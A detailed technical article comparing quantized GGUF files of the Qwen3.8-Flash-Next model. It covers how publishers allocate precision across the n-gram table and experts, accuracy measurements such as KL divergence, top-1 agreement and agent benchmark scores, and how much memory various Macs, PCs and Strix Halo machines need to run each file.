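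Unsloth keeps the table at four bits or more because, it says, the program reads the table in a random access pattern, so heavy compression would damage the model. The other publishers' results don't contradict this, since none of them went below four bits. Llama.cpp's formats would have imposed roughly the same limit anyway. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy the model would lose with a 2-bit or 3-bit table. For saving memory, this is the most valuable open question, because each bit of precision removed from the table would save 6.4 GB.

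The table also made uploading harder for BatiAI. Hugging Face limits a single file to 50 GB, according to BatiAI, and llama.cpp cannot split one tensor across files. For its Q6_K version, BatiAI therefore stored the table as Q5_1, which takes 38.4 GB, instead of Q8_0, which takes 54.4 GB. The limit seems to have been less strict for others, since Atomic Chat lists a version with a 54.4 GB table.

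Atomic Chat chose IQ4_NL for the down matrices, which need blocks of 32 weights, over mxfp4, an open 4-bit floating-point format related to Nvidia's NVFP4. Mxfp4 also has blocks of 32, but its scale is only 8 bits, so it uses 4.25 bits per weight, against 4.5 for IQ4_NL. Using it for the down matrices would save about 1.3 GB. However, llama.cpp's mxfp4 code receives the importance matrix but discards it, so another 23% of the model would be left without calibration.

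Llama.cpp does not allow its lowest-precision formats for a matrix that has no importance data. BatiAI's importance data did not cover the small matrices of the Gated Residual, so its IQ3_XXS version failed with an error until BatiAI set those matrices to IQ4_NL, which added less than 2 MiB per matrix.

### Adding up the 72.5 GB

The estimate below of what is in Unsloth's smallest file uses these constraints and the dimensions from the model card. It assumes the smallest practical format for each part of the experts and the table, and 8.5 bits per weight, the precision of Q8_0, for everything else.

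| Part | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 51.2 billion | 4.5 | 28.8 GB |
| Down matrices of the experts | 40.3 billion | 4.5 | 22.6 GB |
| Gate and up matrices of the experts | 80.5 billion | 1.56 | 15.7 GB |
| Everything else | 4.9 billion | 8.5 | 5.2 GB |
| Total | 176.9 billion | 3.3 | about 72 GB |

The total is within half a gigabyte of the published 72.5 GB. Only the gate and up matrices are stored at close to one bit per weight. They contain less than half of the weights and take up little more than a fifth of the file. The table and the down matrices make up about 70% of it.

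The 1-bit version is unusually large partly because of the n-gram table, which is the reason Unsloth gives, and partly because of the down matrices. If llama.cpp could store the table at 1.56 bits per weight, the file would shrink by about 19 GB. Doing the same for the down matrices would save another 15 GB. With both changes the file would be around 39 GB, but the model's predictions would probably be much worse.

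bartowski's files offer a check, because they follow llama.cpp's standard recipes. The IQ1_S version is 70.1 GB, the IQ1_M version 72.0 GB and the IQ2_XXS version 75.2 GB. Changing only the gate and up matrices from one format to the next should add 1.9 GB and then 3.1 GB. The actual steps are 1.9 GB and 3.2 GB, so the other parts evidently stay almost the same. Unsloth's own step from UD-IQ1_S to UD-IQ1_M, from 72.5 to 74.5 GB, fits the same pattern.

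The split is still an estimate. Unsloth's guide gives each file's total size and says the table has at least four bits, but it does not list a format for every matrix. For instance, Unsloth may keep the gate and up matrices of some layers at a higher precision and use less space for the attention layers to compensate. The figures are also for the August files, which predate version 3.1.

Better versions are not much larger, because each additional bit for the gate and up matrices adds only 10 GB. Unsloth's UD-Q2_K_XL is 78.9 GB, and its "3-bit" UD-IQ3_XXS is 82.0 GB, less than 10 GB larger than the 72.5 GB "1-bit" file. On a machine with 96 GB of memory, there is little reason to choose the smallest version except to leave room for long texts or other programs.

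Experience with 1-bit versions of other models is a poor guide to this one, because the same label can cover different levels of compression. Unsloth's UD-IQ1_S version of Qwen3.8-27B is 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight, and Unsloth advises against using that model's 1-bit versions for tool calls. Unsloth's Flash-Next file with the same label averages 3.3 bits per weight.

### Atomic Chat's recipe

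Atomic Chat instead names its files after their measured average bits per weight. Its recommended version has "4.27bpw" in its name, and the company publishes the complete command for making it. The table compares this recipe with the estimate for Unsloth's smallest file. The comparison shows where each publisher allocates its bits, but it doesn't show which method is better because the two files have different target sizes.

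| Part | Unsloth UD-IQ1_S (estimate) | Atomic Chat 4.27-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 4.5 bits, 29 GB | 6 bits (Q5_1), 38 GB |
| Down matrices | 4.5 bits, 23 GB | 4.5 bits (IQ4_NL), 23 GB |
| Gate and up matrices | 1.6 bits, 16 GB | 2.6 or 3.4 bits (IQ2_S or IQ3_S), 27–28 GB |
| Everything else | 8.5 bits, 5 GB | 8.5 bits (Q8_0), 5 GB |
| Published total | 72.5 GB | 92.9 GB |

Atomic Chat uses nearly half of its extra 20 GB for the n-gram table, which is practical because its instructions leave the table on the SSD. If the whole file has to stay in memory, Atomic Chat's own test of the table at different precisions, together with qtum's, suggests that the space would be better used for the experts.

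The gate and up matrices get the higher precision in 12 of the 48 layers, the first four and the last eight. Atomic Chat chose these layers from its importance statistics. Six of the seven highest values belong to layers between 40 and 46, counting from zero, and the other belongs to layer 0. Layer 1's value is only about a quarter of layer 0's, so the statistics give little reason to include layers 1 to 3. The statistics also measure the size of a layer's inputs, which is an indirect sign of its sensitivity to compression. Atomic Chat reports no direct test, such as compressing one layer at a time and measuring the damage. It doesn't even report a comparison with a file of the same size that spreads the precision evenly across layers.

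Its calibration corpus is unusually well documented. It has 4,967,044 tokens in 3,004 documents, all in the model's chat format. Agentic tasks make up 24.7% of it, code 17.8%, reasoning 14.8%, multilingual text 13.8% and long documents 11.9%. Most of the rest is a sweep through the vocabulary, meant to cover rare tokens. Collecting the statistics took just over three hours on four Nvidia B200 data-center chips. The run processed 4,000 chunks of 512 tokens each, about 2 million tokens in total, so it seems to have used only about two fifths of the corpus.

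Unsloth targets much the same material, including agentic coding, chat and several languages. It said its version 2.0 corpus had more than 1.5 million tokens, but it gives no size or breakdown for 3.0. Both publishers offer their importance matrices for download. Atomic Chat has also published its corpus, so another publisher could repeat its calibration from the start.

Atomic Chat's main claim for the recipe doesn't match its own file list. It says that handling the three obstacles and choosing layers by their statistics cut the KL divergence by 63% "at the same file size", from 0.2277 to 0.0842. The list gives those values for versions of different sizes, 84.9 GB and 92.9 GB. The part that stays in memory grew by 19%, from 45.8 to 54.5 GB, while the part on the SSD shrank slightly.

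The change in format supports the same conclusion. Atomic Chat's notes on naming imply that the smaller version stores the gate and up matrices, the largest group of weights in the model, as IQ1_M, at 1.75 bits. In the larger version they average about 2.8 bits, or about 60% more. The table is stored at about 6 bits in both versions.

Making a file this much larger lowers the divergence considerably, even with the same method. In Unsloth's series, the 90.0 GB file has 35% less divergence than the 82.0 GB one. Unsloth measured on different text, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the extra bits explain a good part of Atomic Chat's improvement. To isolate the effect of the recipe, Atomic Chat would need to build both versions at the same size.

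## How much accuracy the compressed versions lose

Testers can measure how much accuracy a compressed model loses by comparing its predictions with the original's, token by token, or by counting how many tasks it completes. Several publishers have compared predictions for Flash-Next. Unsloth reports that the top-ranked token matches the original's at 77.3% of positions for its smallest file and at 92.3% for its 111.3 GB 4-bit file. Task results are scarcer. The most striking is Unsloth's own report that a 1-bit version scored 54.0% on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1, close to the original's 58.7%.

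### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

To compare predictions, a tester runs the same text through the original and the compressed model. At each position, both models calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence at that position is:

D = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the compressed model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if all the probabilities match, and it grows as they differ more. Publishers usually report the mean over all positions. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where both models give the same token the highest probability.

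Suppose a text reads "She poured the coffee into a" and only three tokens can follow. The table shows two possible sets of predictions.

| | cup | mug | glass | KL divergence | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite, original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Clear favourite, compressed | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.023 | yes |
| Near-tie, original | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | | |
| Near-tie, compressed | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | no |

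With the clear favourite, the divergence is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.35) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.15), or about 0.023. With the near-tie, it is about 25 times smaller, but the first choice changes only in that case. Neither measure distinguishes a harmless change, such as "mug" for "cup", from a single wrong digit that can ruin a calculation.

Mean KL divergence and the share of changed first choices are closely related when the model and the text stay the same. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The share of changed choices grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed choices, so an improvement sounds larger when a publisher states it as KL divergence than as changed choices.

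### Unsloth's measurements

The table gives Unsloth's results for its August files. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many percentage points of agreement each file gains per additional gigabyte over the next smaller file.

| Version | Size | Top-1 agreement | Mean KL divergence | Points gained per extra GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 72.5 GB | 77.3% | 0.396 | – |
| UD-IQ1_M | 74.5 GB | 79.7% | 0.315 | 1.18 |
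| UD-Q2_K_XL | 78.9 GB | 82.7% | 0.225 | 0.69 |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 82.0 GB | 85.4% | 0.165 | 0.87 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 90.0 GB | 88.3% | 0.107 | 0.36 |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 93.7 GB | 89.6% | 0.084 | 0.33 |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 111.3 GB | 92.3% | 0.047 | 0.15 |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 158.3 GB | 93.7% | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| UD-Q6_K_XL | 169.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| Q8_0 | 188.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 | 0.002 |

Unsloth advertises 80% agreement for a 1-bit version of about 75 GB, which matches UD-IQ1_M, the second-smallest file. The smallest file has 77.3% agreement.

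The figures are consistent with one another. In all ten rows, the share of changed first choices divided by the square root of the divergence is 0.36, as Felicio's relation predicts for one model on one text.

The first additional gigabytes improve agreement the most. Going from 72.5 to 82.0 GB adds 8 points, and another 12 GB adds 4. The next 17.6 GB, up to UD-Q4_K_XL, adds 2.7 points. Another 77 GB adds less than 2 points, so a user with room for UD-Q4_K_XL has little reason to download anything larger. Q8_0 is 19 GB larger than UD-Q6_K_XL and practically identical to it in this test.

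Unsloth's guide does not identify the text used for these measurements, and the same file can score very differently on different text. A Hacker News commenter who tested several compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller related model, found much higher divergence and much lower agreement on records of agents at work than on chats or Wikipedia. The commenter suggested that a file with 99% agreement on Wikipedia might reach only 90% on coding, but published no measurements. If Unsloth used ordinary prose, agreement would probably be lower for coding agents than the table shows.

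### Why even the 8-bit version agrees only 94% of the time

Disagreement at almost 6% of positions looks high for 8-bit weights, which are rounded very finely, but much of it probably comes from near-ties between tokens. *Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ*, the page for an 8-bit version of the 27B model, reports 96.22% agreement with the original over 142,727 positions. The 8-bit version chose a different token 22.83% of the time where the original's leading tokens were almost tied, compared with 0.79% where the original was confident.

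Some predictions differ even without compression. FriendliAI's *Which of the four builds* replays an unquantized model's live predictions through a slightly different calculation and finds 99.10% agreement. Flash-Next has the same kind of noise. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* (Soomin33, 2026) describes a version for two 64 GB graphics cards whose output varied between runs even when the program always picked the most probable token. The arrangement of data in memory changed the results slightly, enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. At about 1% of steps, the top two tokens were close enough for this to happen easily.

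In a mixture-of-experts model, a small error can also change which experts process a token. *MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) gives the example of two experts at the cut-off with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, where a tiny error swaps them and sends the token to a different expert. Soomin33 kept Flash-Next's routers at 16 bits for this reason, along with the indexer that selects blocks of text for sparse attention. Routing may explain only a small part of the disagreement, though. In two other mixture-of-experts models compressed to 4 bits, Felicio attributed 7–15% of the changed first-choice tokens to changes in routing.

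Near-ties, noise and routing are plausible causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to Unsloth's result. Finer rounding of the weights would probably help very little. Each extra bit halves the rounding step, and for small errors the divergence grows with the square of the error, so one more bit should cut the divergence to about a quarter. It falls by only 2% from UD-Q6_K_XL to Q8_0. Even though some matrices have 8 bits in both files, the drop would be larger if rounding were the main cause. Felicio's median divergence for plain 8-bit rounding in other models was 0.0009, about a thirtieth of Flash-Next's.

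The remaining disagreement must therefore come mostly from something the two largest files have in common. It could be the model's sensitivity to tiny errors, or a difference in how the test program ran the original and compressed versions. A tester could find out by running the full-precision model twice with different settings and comparing the results, but Unsloth's guide doesn't report such a comparison. Until someone makes one, 94% is better read as the highest score a file can realistically get on Unsloth's test than as a measure of the damage from 8-bit rounding. UD-Q4_K_XL scores less than 2 points lower.

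### Atomic Chat's and qtum's tests

Atomic Chat tested its files on 87 passages of 4,096 tokens each, about 356,000 tokens in total, taken from neutral text kept out of its calibration corpus. It ran every test on one machine and compared each version with the same full-precision predictions. At 4,096 tokens, sparse attention starts to skip parts of the text, which it doesn't do on the 512-token passages used for calibration.

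| Atomic Chat version | Size | Top-1 agreement | Mean KL divergence | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 bits per weight | 84.9 GB | 82.68% | 0.2277 | 1.102 |
| 4.27 bits per weight | 92.9 GB | 89.49% | 0.0842 | 1.026 |
| 5.00 bits per weight | 110.5 GB | 89.55% | 0.0837 | 1.026 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the token that comes next, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Compression can raise some of these probabilities and lower others, so the changes partly cancel out. Unsloth therefore rejects perplexity as a measure of compression error and recommends KL divergence.

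Atomic Chat's figures support its recommendation of the middle version. The largest version is 17.6 GB bigger than the middle one, mainly because of its n-gram table, but is not measurably more accurate. The smallest is 8 GB smaller than the middle one but changes the model's first choice at 17.3% of positions instead of 10.5%. Moving from the smallest to the middle version reduces divergence by 63% and changed first choices by 39%.

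At about 93 GB, Unsloth's and Atomic Chat's files score almost the same. Unsloth's UD-IQ4_XS has 89.55% agreement and a divergence of 0.0836 at 93.7 GB, compared with 89.49% and 0.0842 for Atomic Chat's 92.9 GB file. These results can't rank them, because the publishers used different texts. Felicio examined pairs of compressed copies whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. When both copies were tested on the same text, the one with the lower divergence had fewer changed choices in all but 0.2% of pairs. When two copies of a model were tested on different texts, the one with the lower divergence had more changed choices in 8.1% of pairs. The gap between Unsloth's and Atomic Chat's files is under 1%, so a slight difference in the difficulty of the texts could reverse it.

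Atomic Chat makes the same point about comparisons and says that it downloaded other publishers' files to measure them itself, but the table on its download page covers only its own three versions. Atomic Chat also says on the page that 4-bit and larger files stay "within a point or two" of full precision on benchmarks, but the page gives no benchmark scores for any compressed file.

On a very short Wikipedia test, qtum measured much larger increases in perplexity for the smaller versions. The original scores 1.72, a 128 GB version 1.84, a 90 GB version 2.78 and an 82 GB version 4.41. The 90 GB version's perplexity is 62% higher than the original's, while Atomic Chat reports a 10% increase for a smaller file, but qtum warns readers not to compare its results with anyone else's.

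The original model's perplexity of 1.72 in qtum's test is unusually low. It means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 58%, compared with 25% on Atomic Chat's text. The model may have memorized some of the test's Wikipedia passages in training. If so, the test partly measures how much memorized text the compressed versions have lost, and probably exaggerates the damage to ordinary use.

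### From tokens to tasks

A coding agent may write tens of thousands of tokens on one task, and each token influences the ones after it. If every token had an independent 94.1% chance of matching the original model's choice, only 14% of 32-token passages would match in full. At 77.3%, only 0.03% would. Disagreements tend to cluster, so actual passages match more often than this. An answer can also differ from the original model's and still be correct.

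*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes KL divergence, which measures how much a compressed model's outputs differ from the original's, from accuracy, which measures capability by how many questions the model gets right. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, as long as equal numbers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested what this means for choosing a file. They ran 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, tool use and other skills. Every change in a score comes from tasks gained and tasks lost:

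compressed score = original score + (tasks gained − tasks lost) / number of tasks

KL divergence predicted fairly well how many task results would change after compression, but gave little indication of whether they would improve or worsen. For example, if the original solves 60 of 100 tasks and ten results change, the compressed version could gain five and lose five and still solve 60, or gain two and lose eight and solve only 54.

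Across all the versions, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for the Qwen model and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. Top-1 agreement also predicted scores across the full set but not among these closest versions. ByteShape employees wrote the study, and the company's own compressed files were among those tested, but the pattern held for two very different models and across 14 ways of measuring.

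For the Qwen model, divergence had no useful correlation with task performance below 0.064. Unsloth's four largest Flash-Next files are below that figure, so their small differences in divergence may not help predict which one completes more tasks. However, the limit was only 0.027 for Devstral, and it depends on the test text. Among the more heavily compressed versions, higher divergence was a good warning sign of worse task performance, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.94. Unsloth's smallest Flash-Next files, with divergences between 0.2 and 0.4, are therefore the most likely to perform worse on tasks.

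The size of that loss is harder to predict. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B from which weights had been removed by different methods. The copies had the same divergence on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed choices, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### The warning about 1-bit agents

When Unsloth released its files for Qwen3.8-27B in August, it warned against using 1-bit files as agents. It based the warning on a test called Divergence-300, which uses 300 examples from coding and terminal tasks, mathematics competitions, long documents and texts in non-Latin scripts. Unsloth kept these examples out of its calibration corpus. The original model and each compressed version wrote 32 tokens for every example, always picking the most probable one. The score appears to be the share of examples on which all 32 tokens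 match.

The 27B model's 2-bit version, UD-Q2_K_XL, scored about 25%, and the smaller UD-IQ2_S scored below 10%. Unsloth reported that versions smaller than UD-Q2_K_XL often repeated themselves endlessly. The 1-bit versions sometimes gave empty answers when reasoning was off, and they failed to call tools or kept calling them without stopping. Unsloth recommended the 1-bit versions only for short general-knowledge questions.

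An independent test supports the warning for that model. For *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented graphics chips to run Unsloth's files on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the 17 GB 4-bit version matched full precision. The 2-bit version scored noticeably lower and wrote about a quarter more tokens on tasks that both solved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 1-bit versions scored around the level of random guessing. More reasoning lowered their scores because they more often ran out of tokens before answering.

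Unsloth compressed the 1-bit files for Flash-Next much less than those for the 27B model. Even excluding the n-gram table, the smallest Flash-Next file averages roughly 2.8 bits per weight. That is close to the 2.9 bits of UD-Q2_K_XL, the version of the 27B model that Unsloth recommends instead of the 1-bit ones. Unsloth's guide to Flash-Next does not repeat the warning about 1-bit files.

Token agreement gives less reason for confidence. Unsloth reports about 72% for the 27B model's smallest file and 77.3% for Flash-Next's, a modest gap for such a large difference in bits. In its August warning, Unsloth used 77% agreement as an example of a figure that looks acceptable while the Divergence-300 score is only 8%. Its guide and release notes give no Divergence-300 score for Flash-Next, so task scores are the best evidence on whether the model's 1-bit files can work as agents.

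### Unsloth's November results

Unsloth published two such scores in November with version 3.1 of its method. The 1-bit version of Flash-Next scored 54.0% on DeepSWE 1.1 and 68.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A model that could not call tools would fail nearly every task in both tests, so the general advice against using 1-bit models as agents does not apply to this file.

The full-precision baseline for DeepSWE is the 58.7 reported on Qwen's model card. On these figures, the 1-bit version keeps 92% of the original's score. It would also be well ahead of the uncompressed 27B model, which scores 42.2 and takes up 55 GB. This suggests that a heavily compressed large model can be the better coding agent for anyone with enough memory for either.

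The comparison is only approximate, because Qwen and Unsloth ran the tests separately. Qwen's score is the better of its two results and came from the mini-SWE-agent harness. Qwen allowed 256,000 tokens of context and sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens. Unsloth does not name its harness or give the number of runs in the text of its announcement. If Unsloth used a different harness, that could account for much of the 4.7-point gap, or could make the gap look smaller than it is.

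The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result is harder to interpret because Qwen's card has no score for Flash-Next on that test. The 68.3% score shows that the compressed model is capable, but not how much accuracy it lost. Unsloth could settle both questions by running the full-precision model in the same harness and publishing its scores.

The November scores also come from a newer file than the one in the August table. Unsloth calls the newer file only the "1-bit quant", which could mean either UD-IQ1_S or UD-IQ1_M. People who downloaded a 1-bit version in August therefore cannot assume that their copy performs as well.

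Accuracy losses in other models don't reliably predict the loss in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* found that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B compressed to about 2 bits scored within the margin of error of the original, while some 4-bit versions of MiniMax M2.5 scored far below the original MiniMax model.

### Smaller tests of Flash-Next

The other task tests of Flash-Next are small, and most come from the publishers of the files. Soomin33's version, which is not a GGUF file, stores the experts at about 6 bits and takes up roughly 156 GB, close to the size of Unsloth's UD-Q5_K_XL. It answered 139 of 160 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, or 86.9%, before Soomin33 stopped the run. Qwen reports 91.7 for the original. Seven of the failures in Soomin33's run were answers cut off at the 65,536-token limit.

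Soomin33 then raised the limit to 260,000 tokens. Correct answers rose from 70 to 75 on the 79 questions completed under both limits. A user who sets a short output limit could therefore mistake unfinished reasoning for damage from compression. The same version solved all nine SWE-bench Pro tasks that Soomin33 tried, but nine tasks are too few to compare with Qwen's score of 62.5.

Yobo2u compared a 4-bit AWQ version with a baseline on 148 cases and found no case that the baseline passed and the compressed version failed. The compressed version passed all 25 tool-use cases, all 10 that involved reading text in images, and all 3 that required finding information in about 30,000 tokens of text. This is good evidence that compression did not seriously damage the model, but the cases were too easy to reveal a small loss on difficult work.

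BatiAI ran the most detailed checks on GGUF files, and its 97.5 GB IQ4_XS version passed all seven functional tests. In one test, the model had to choose among 12 tools while following 25 rules. In another, it had to use the result of one tool call correctly in the next, which is the basic skill an agent needs.

An outside tester then ran the same file on a Mac Studio with reasoning off. It passed the checks in Korean, Python, tool use and structured output but got both arithmetic problems wrong. For 127 × 89 + 364/13 − 42, it answered 11,323 instead of 11,289. BatiAI now advises users to give the model a calculator. Neither BatiAI nor the tester reports the full-precision model's answers to these problems, so compression may not have caused the errors.

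Another fault appeared in both IQ4_XS and the larger Q6_K, although BatiAI nearly blamed it on compression. When asked for an explanation of about 400 characters, the model sometimes spent its entire budget of 6,000 tokens counting characters and never answered. In a single run of each file, only IQ4_XS failed this way. BatiAI then ran each file five times, three with the length requirement and two without. IQ4_XS answered once with the requirement and Q6_K never did, but both answered every time without it.

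## How much memory is needed, and what can stay on disk

Accuracy improves noticeably up to Unsloth's 111.3 GB file, so most people will want the largest version up to that size that their machine can run. Unsloth puts the minimum at 75 GB of memory, but Atomic Chat ran an 85 GB file on a laptop with 64 GB of memory by leaving the n-gram table on the SSD.

### Unsloth's requirements

Unsloth gives its memory requirements as the sum of RAM and VRAM, so a PC with 64 GB of RAM and a 32 GB graphics card counts as a 96 GB machine. The table lists these requirements beside the file sizes.

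| Version | File size | Memory required | With MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 72.5–74.5 GB | 75 GB | 76 GB |
| 2-bit | 78.9 GB | 79 GB | 80 GB |
| 3-bit | 82.0–90.0 GB | 90 GB | 91 GB |
| 4-bit | 93.7–111.3 GB | 96–114 GB | 97–115 GB |
| 5-bit | 158.3 GB | 163 GB | 164 GB |
| 8-bit | 188.2 GB | 200 GB | 200 GB |
| BF16 | 355 GB | 355 GB | 355 GB |

Most of the memory requirements are little more than the file sizes. The 2-bit requirement leaves 0.1 GB for the KV cache, the operating system and everything else on the machine. Unsloth itself recommends a 96 GB machine for the smallest version. The allowance for MTP, the optional layer that drafts tokens ahead, is 1 GB in most rows, but the smallest MTP file Unsloth lists is 1.91 GB and the 8-bit one is 2.79 GB.

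Publishers give file sizes in decimal gigabytes, but a computer sold with "128 GB" of memory has 128 GiB, or 137 decimal gigabytes, so it can hold slightly more than its label suggests. The next table lists the memory of common machines in decimal gigabytes, with a suggested version for each that leaves roughly 20 GB or more for other uses.

| Machine | Memory in decimal GB | Version to start with |
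|---|---|---|
| Mac with 64 GB | 69 | Atomic Chat's 84.9 GB version, with the n-gram table on the SSD |
| PC with 64 GB of RAM and a 24 GB card | 94 | Unsloth's UD-IQ1_M (74.5 GB), or a larger one with the table on the SSD |
| PC with 64 GB of RAM and a 32 GB card | 103 | UD-IQ3_XXS (82.0 GB) |
| Mac with 96 GB | 103 | UD-IQ3_XXS (82.0 GB) |
| Mac, DGX Spark or Strix Halo with 128 GB | 137 | UD-IQ4_XS (93.7 GB) |

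Macs with more memory can run the larger files. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists a 6-bit version whose memory use peaked at 156.3 GB on a 256 GB machine.

A file's actual size is a safer guide than an estimate from its label. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* estimates the Q4_K_M weights at 110.1 GB by multiplying 180 billion parameters by 4.89 bits, but the Q4_K_M files from vumpt and bartowski are about 120 GB.

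### RAM and graphics memory in a PC

On a PC, the total memory matters less than how the model is divided between RAM and the graphics card. Bartlett (2026), in *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, ran the model on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card. One llama.cpp setting keeps all the selectable experts in RAM and puts the attention layers, shared experts and output matrix on the card. These used only 5,368 MiB of the card's 24,576 MiB, while the selectable experts needed 45.3 GiB of RAM.

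Bartlett then moved the experts from 19 of the 48 layers to the card, which filled 23,652 MiB of its memory. This made the model faster and freed some RAM. A modest card can therefore hold the parts that every token uses, but the computer needs enough RAM for the remaining experts.

Bartlett predicts, but has not tested, that a 12 GB RTX 3060 with 64 GB of RAM would beat an RTX 3090 with 32 GB. The prediction assumes that the 3090 machine would read as much from its SSD as a 3060 machine with 32 GB did. It would probably read less, because with 19 layers on the 3090, the remaining experts take up about 27 GiB, which nearly fits in 32 GB of RAM.

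### A budget for a 128 GB machine

Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* tests Atomic Chat's 92.9 GB version and Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL on a 128 GB Strix Halo computer. The budget below uses that test's figures for the weights and the system, plus a KV cache size calculated from the model's dimensions. Linux has about 135 GB available on such a machine because the firmware and graphics driver reserve a little.

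| Use of memory, in decimal GB | Atomic Chat, 92.9 GB | Unsloth UD-Q4_K_XL, 111.3 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without the n-gram table | 54.5 | about 79 |
| N-gram table | 38.4 | about 32 |
| KV cache for 131,072 tokens, at 16 bits | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Operating system and other programs | about 10 | about 10 |
| Total | 106 | 125 |
| Left over | 29 | 10 |

By calculation, both files fit in memory. Sleeping Robots reports 109 GB in use out of 125 with the Atomic Chat file. If those figures are in GiB, as the total of 125 suggests, about 117 decimal GB were in use, 11 GB more than the budget. The image encoder, working buffers and cached files could account for the difference. The computer had also moved 5.4 GB to swap space on disk.

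With the Unsloth file, an extra 11 GB would use all the remaining memory. This matches Sleeping Robots' experience, with only 1–2 GB free at a context of 8,000 tokens and a crash at 32,000. A file of about 93 GB is more practical on a 128 GB machine, and loses less than 3 points of top-1 agreement by Unsloth's measurements.

Most of the gap of almost 25 GB must come from the experts, which hold nearly all the weights outside the table. Sleeping Robots attributes the larger footprint to Unsloth's decision to store the embedding and output matrices at 8 bits, but those two matrices have about 1.3 billion weights and take up only roughly 1.4 GB at that precision.

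Context length affects memory use much less. Sleeping Robots expects an increase from 131,072 to 262,144 tokens to use about 8 GiB more memory, but the cache itself grows by only 3.3 GB at 16 bits, or about half that at 8 bits.

### How much the graphics chip may claim

On Strix Halo, Linux by default lets the graphics chip map only about half of the unified memory, according to AMD (2026). In AMD's example the limit is 62.8 GiB (67 GB), which is enough for the 54.5 GB of weights in Atomic Chat's file plus a cache, but not for the 79 GB in Unsloth's.

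Users can raise the limit with a command, `amd-ttm --set 100` in AMD's example, and a restart. AMD advises against reserving a large block of memory for graphics in the computer's firmware, because that memory would be no faster and other programs could not use it.

In a Hacker News thread from the day before the release, garo-pro's *Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next releasing tomorrow (125B a6B)*, one commenter wrote that the model "doesn't fit" on Strix Halo because the graphics chip can use only 90 GB. AMD's documentation contradicts that limit. Besides the 100 GB example, AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* allocates 120 GB and shows the driver reporting that amount. Geerling's *Increasing the VRAM allocation on AMD AI APUs under Linux* gives settings that work out to 108 GB.

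The figure may come from a software limit. In *Llama.cpp/vLLM Toolboxes for LLM inference on Strix Halo*, a user had set the shared limit to 131,072 MiB and reserved another 512 MiB, but llama.cpp listed only 87,722 MiB (92 GB) through Vulkan, one of its interfaces to the graphics chip. That is two thirds of the combined setting, which suggests that the limit comes from the Vulkan driver, not the hardware. The figure could also come from a reply in TheSysRat's *Is in the plan possiblities like 96GB VRAM alocate for AMD Ryzen*, which gives settings for 90 GB as an example.

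The commenter was answering a question about the FP8 version, which is too large for any 128 GB machine. A 90 GB limit, even if real, would not rule out the compressed files, because the n-gram table can stay outside the graphics chip's share of memory and the rest of UD-Q4_K_XL takes up about 79 GB.

Raising the limit doesn't add memory. *Running a 122B MoE model on a laptop APU* describes a Strix Halo machine with a 120 GiB limit where Linux repeatedly ran out of memory and killed a program running a 105 GB model. The DGX Spark also needs spare memory. Pocharlies ran the model across two of them and found that startup took about 8 minutes with 7 GB free on each machine, but one startup step hung for about 27 minutes with 2 GB free.

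### Memory mapping

Llama.cpp normally loads a model through memory mapping (mmap), which lets it address the file as if the contents were already in memory, instead of copying the whole file into its own memory. The operating system divides the file into pages, typically 4 KiB on a PC and 16 KiB on an Apple-silicon Mac. When llama.cpp first accesses a page, the system reads it from the SSD and keeps a copy in the page cache, which occupies otherwise unused RAM.

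If another program needs that RAM, the system can discard the copy immediately, because the original is still in the file. If a program has instead copied the model into its own memory, the system has to write those pages to swap space before it can free the RAM, then read them back when the program needs them.

Sleeping Robots normally turns memory mapping off on Strix Halo, but warns that doing so with this model forces the whole n-gram table into RAM and causes a crash. When Bartlett tried loading an 82 GB file without memory mapping on the 3090 machine, the computer began swapping and its speed became erratic.

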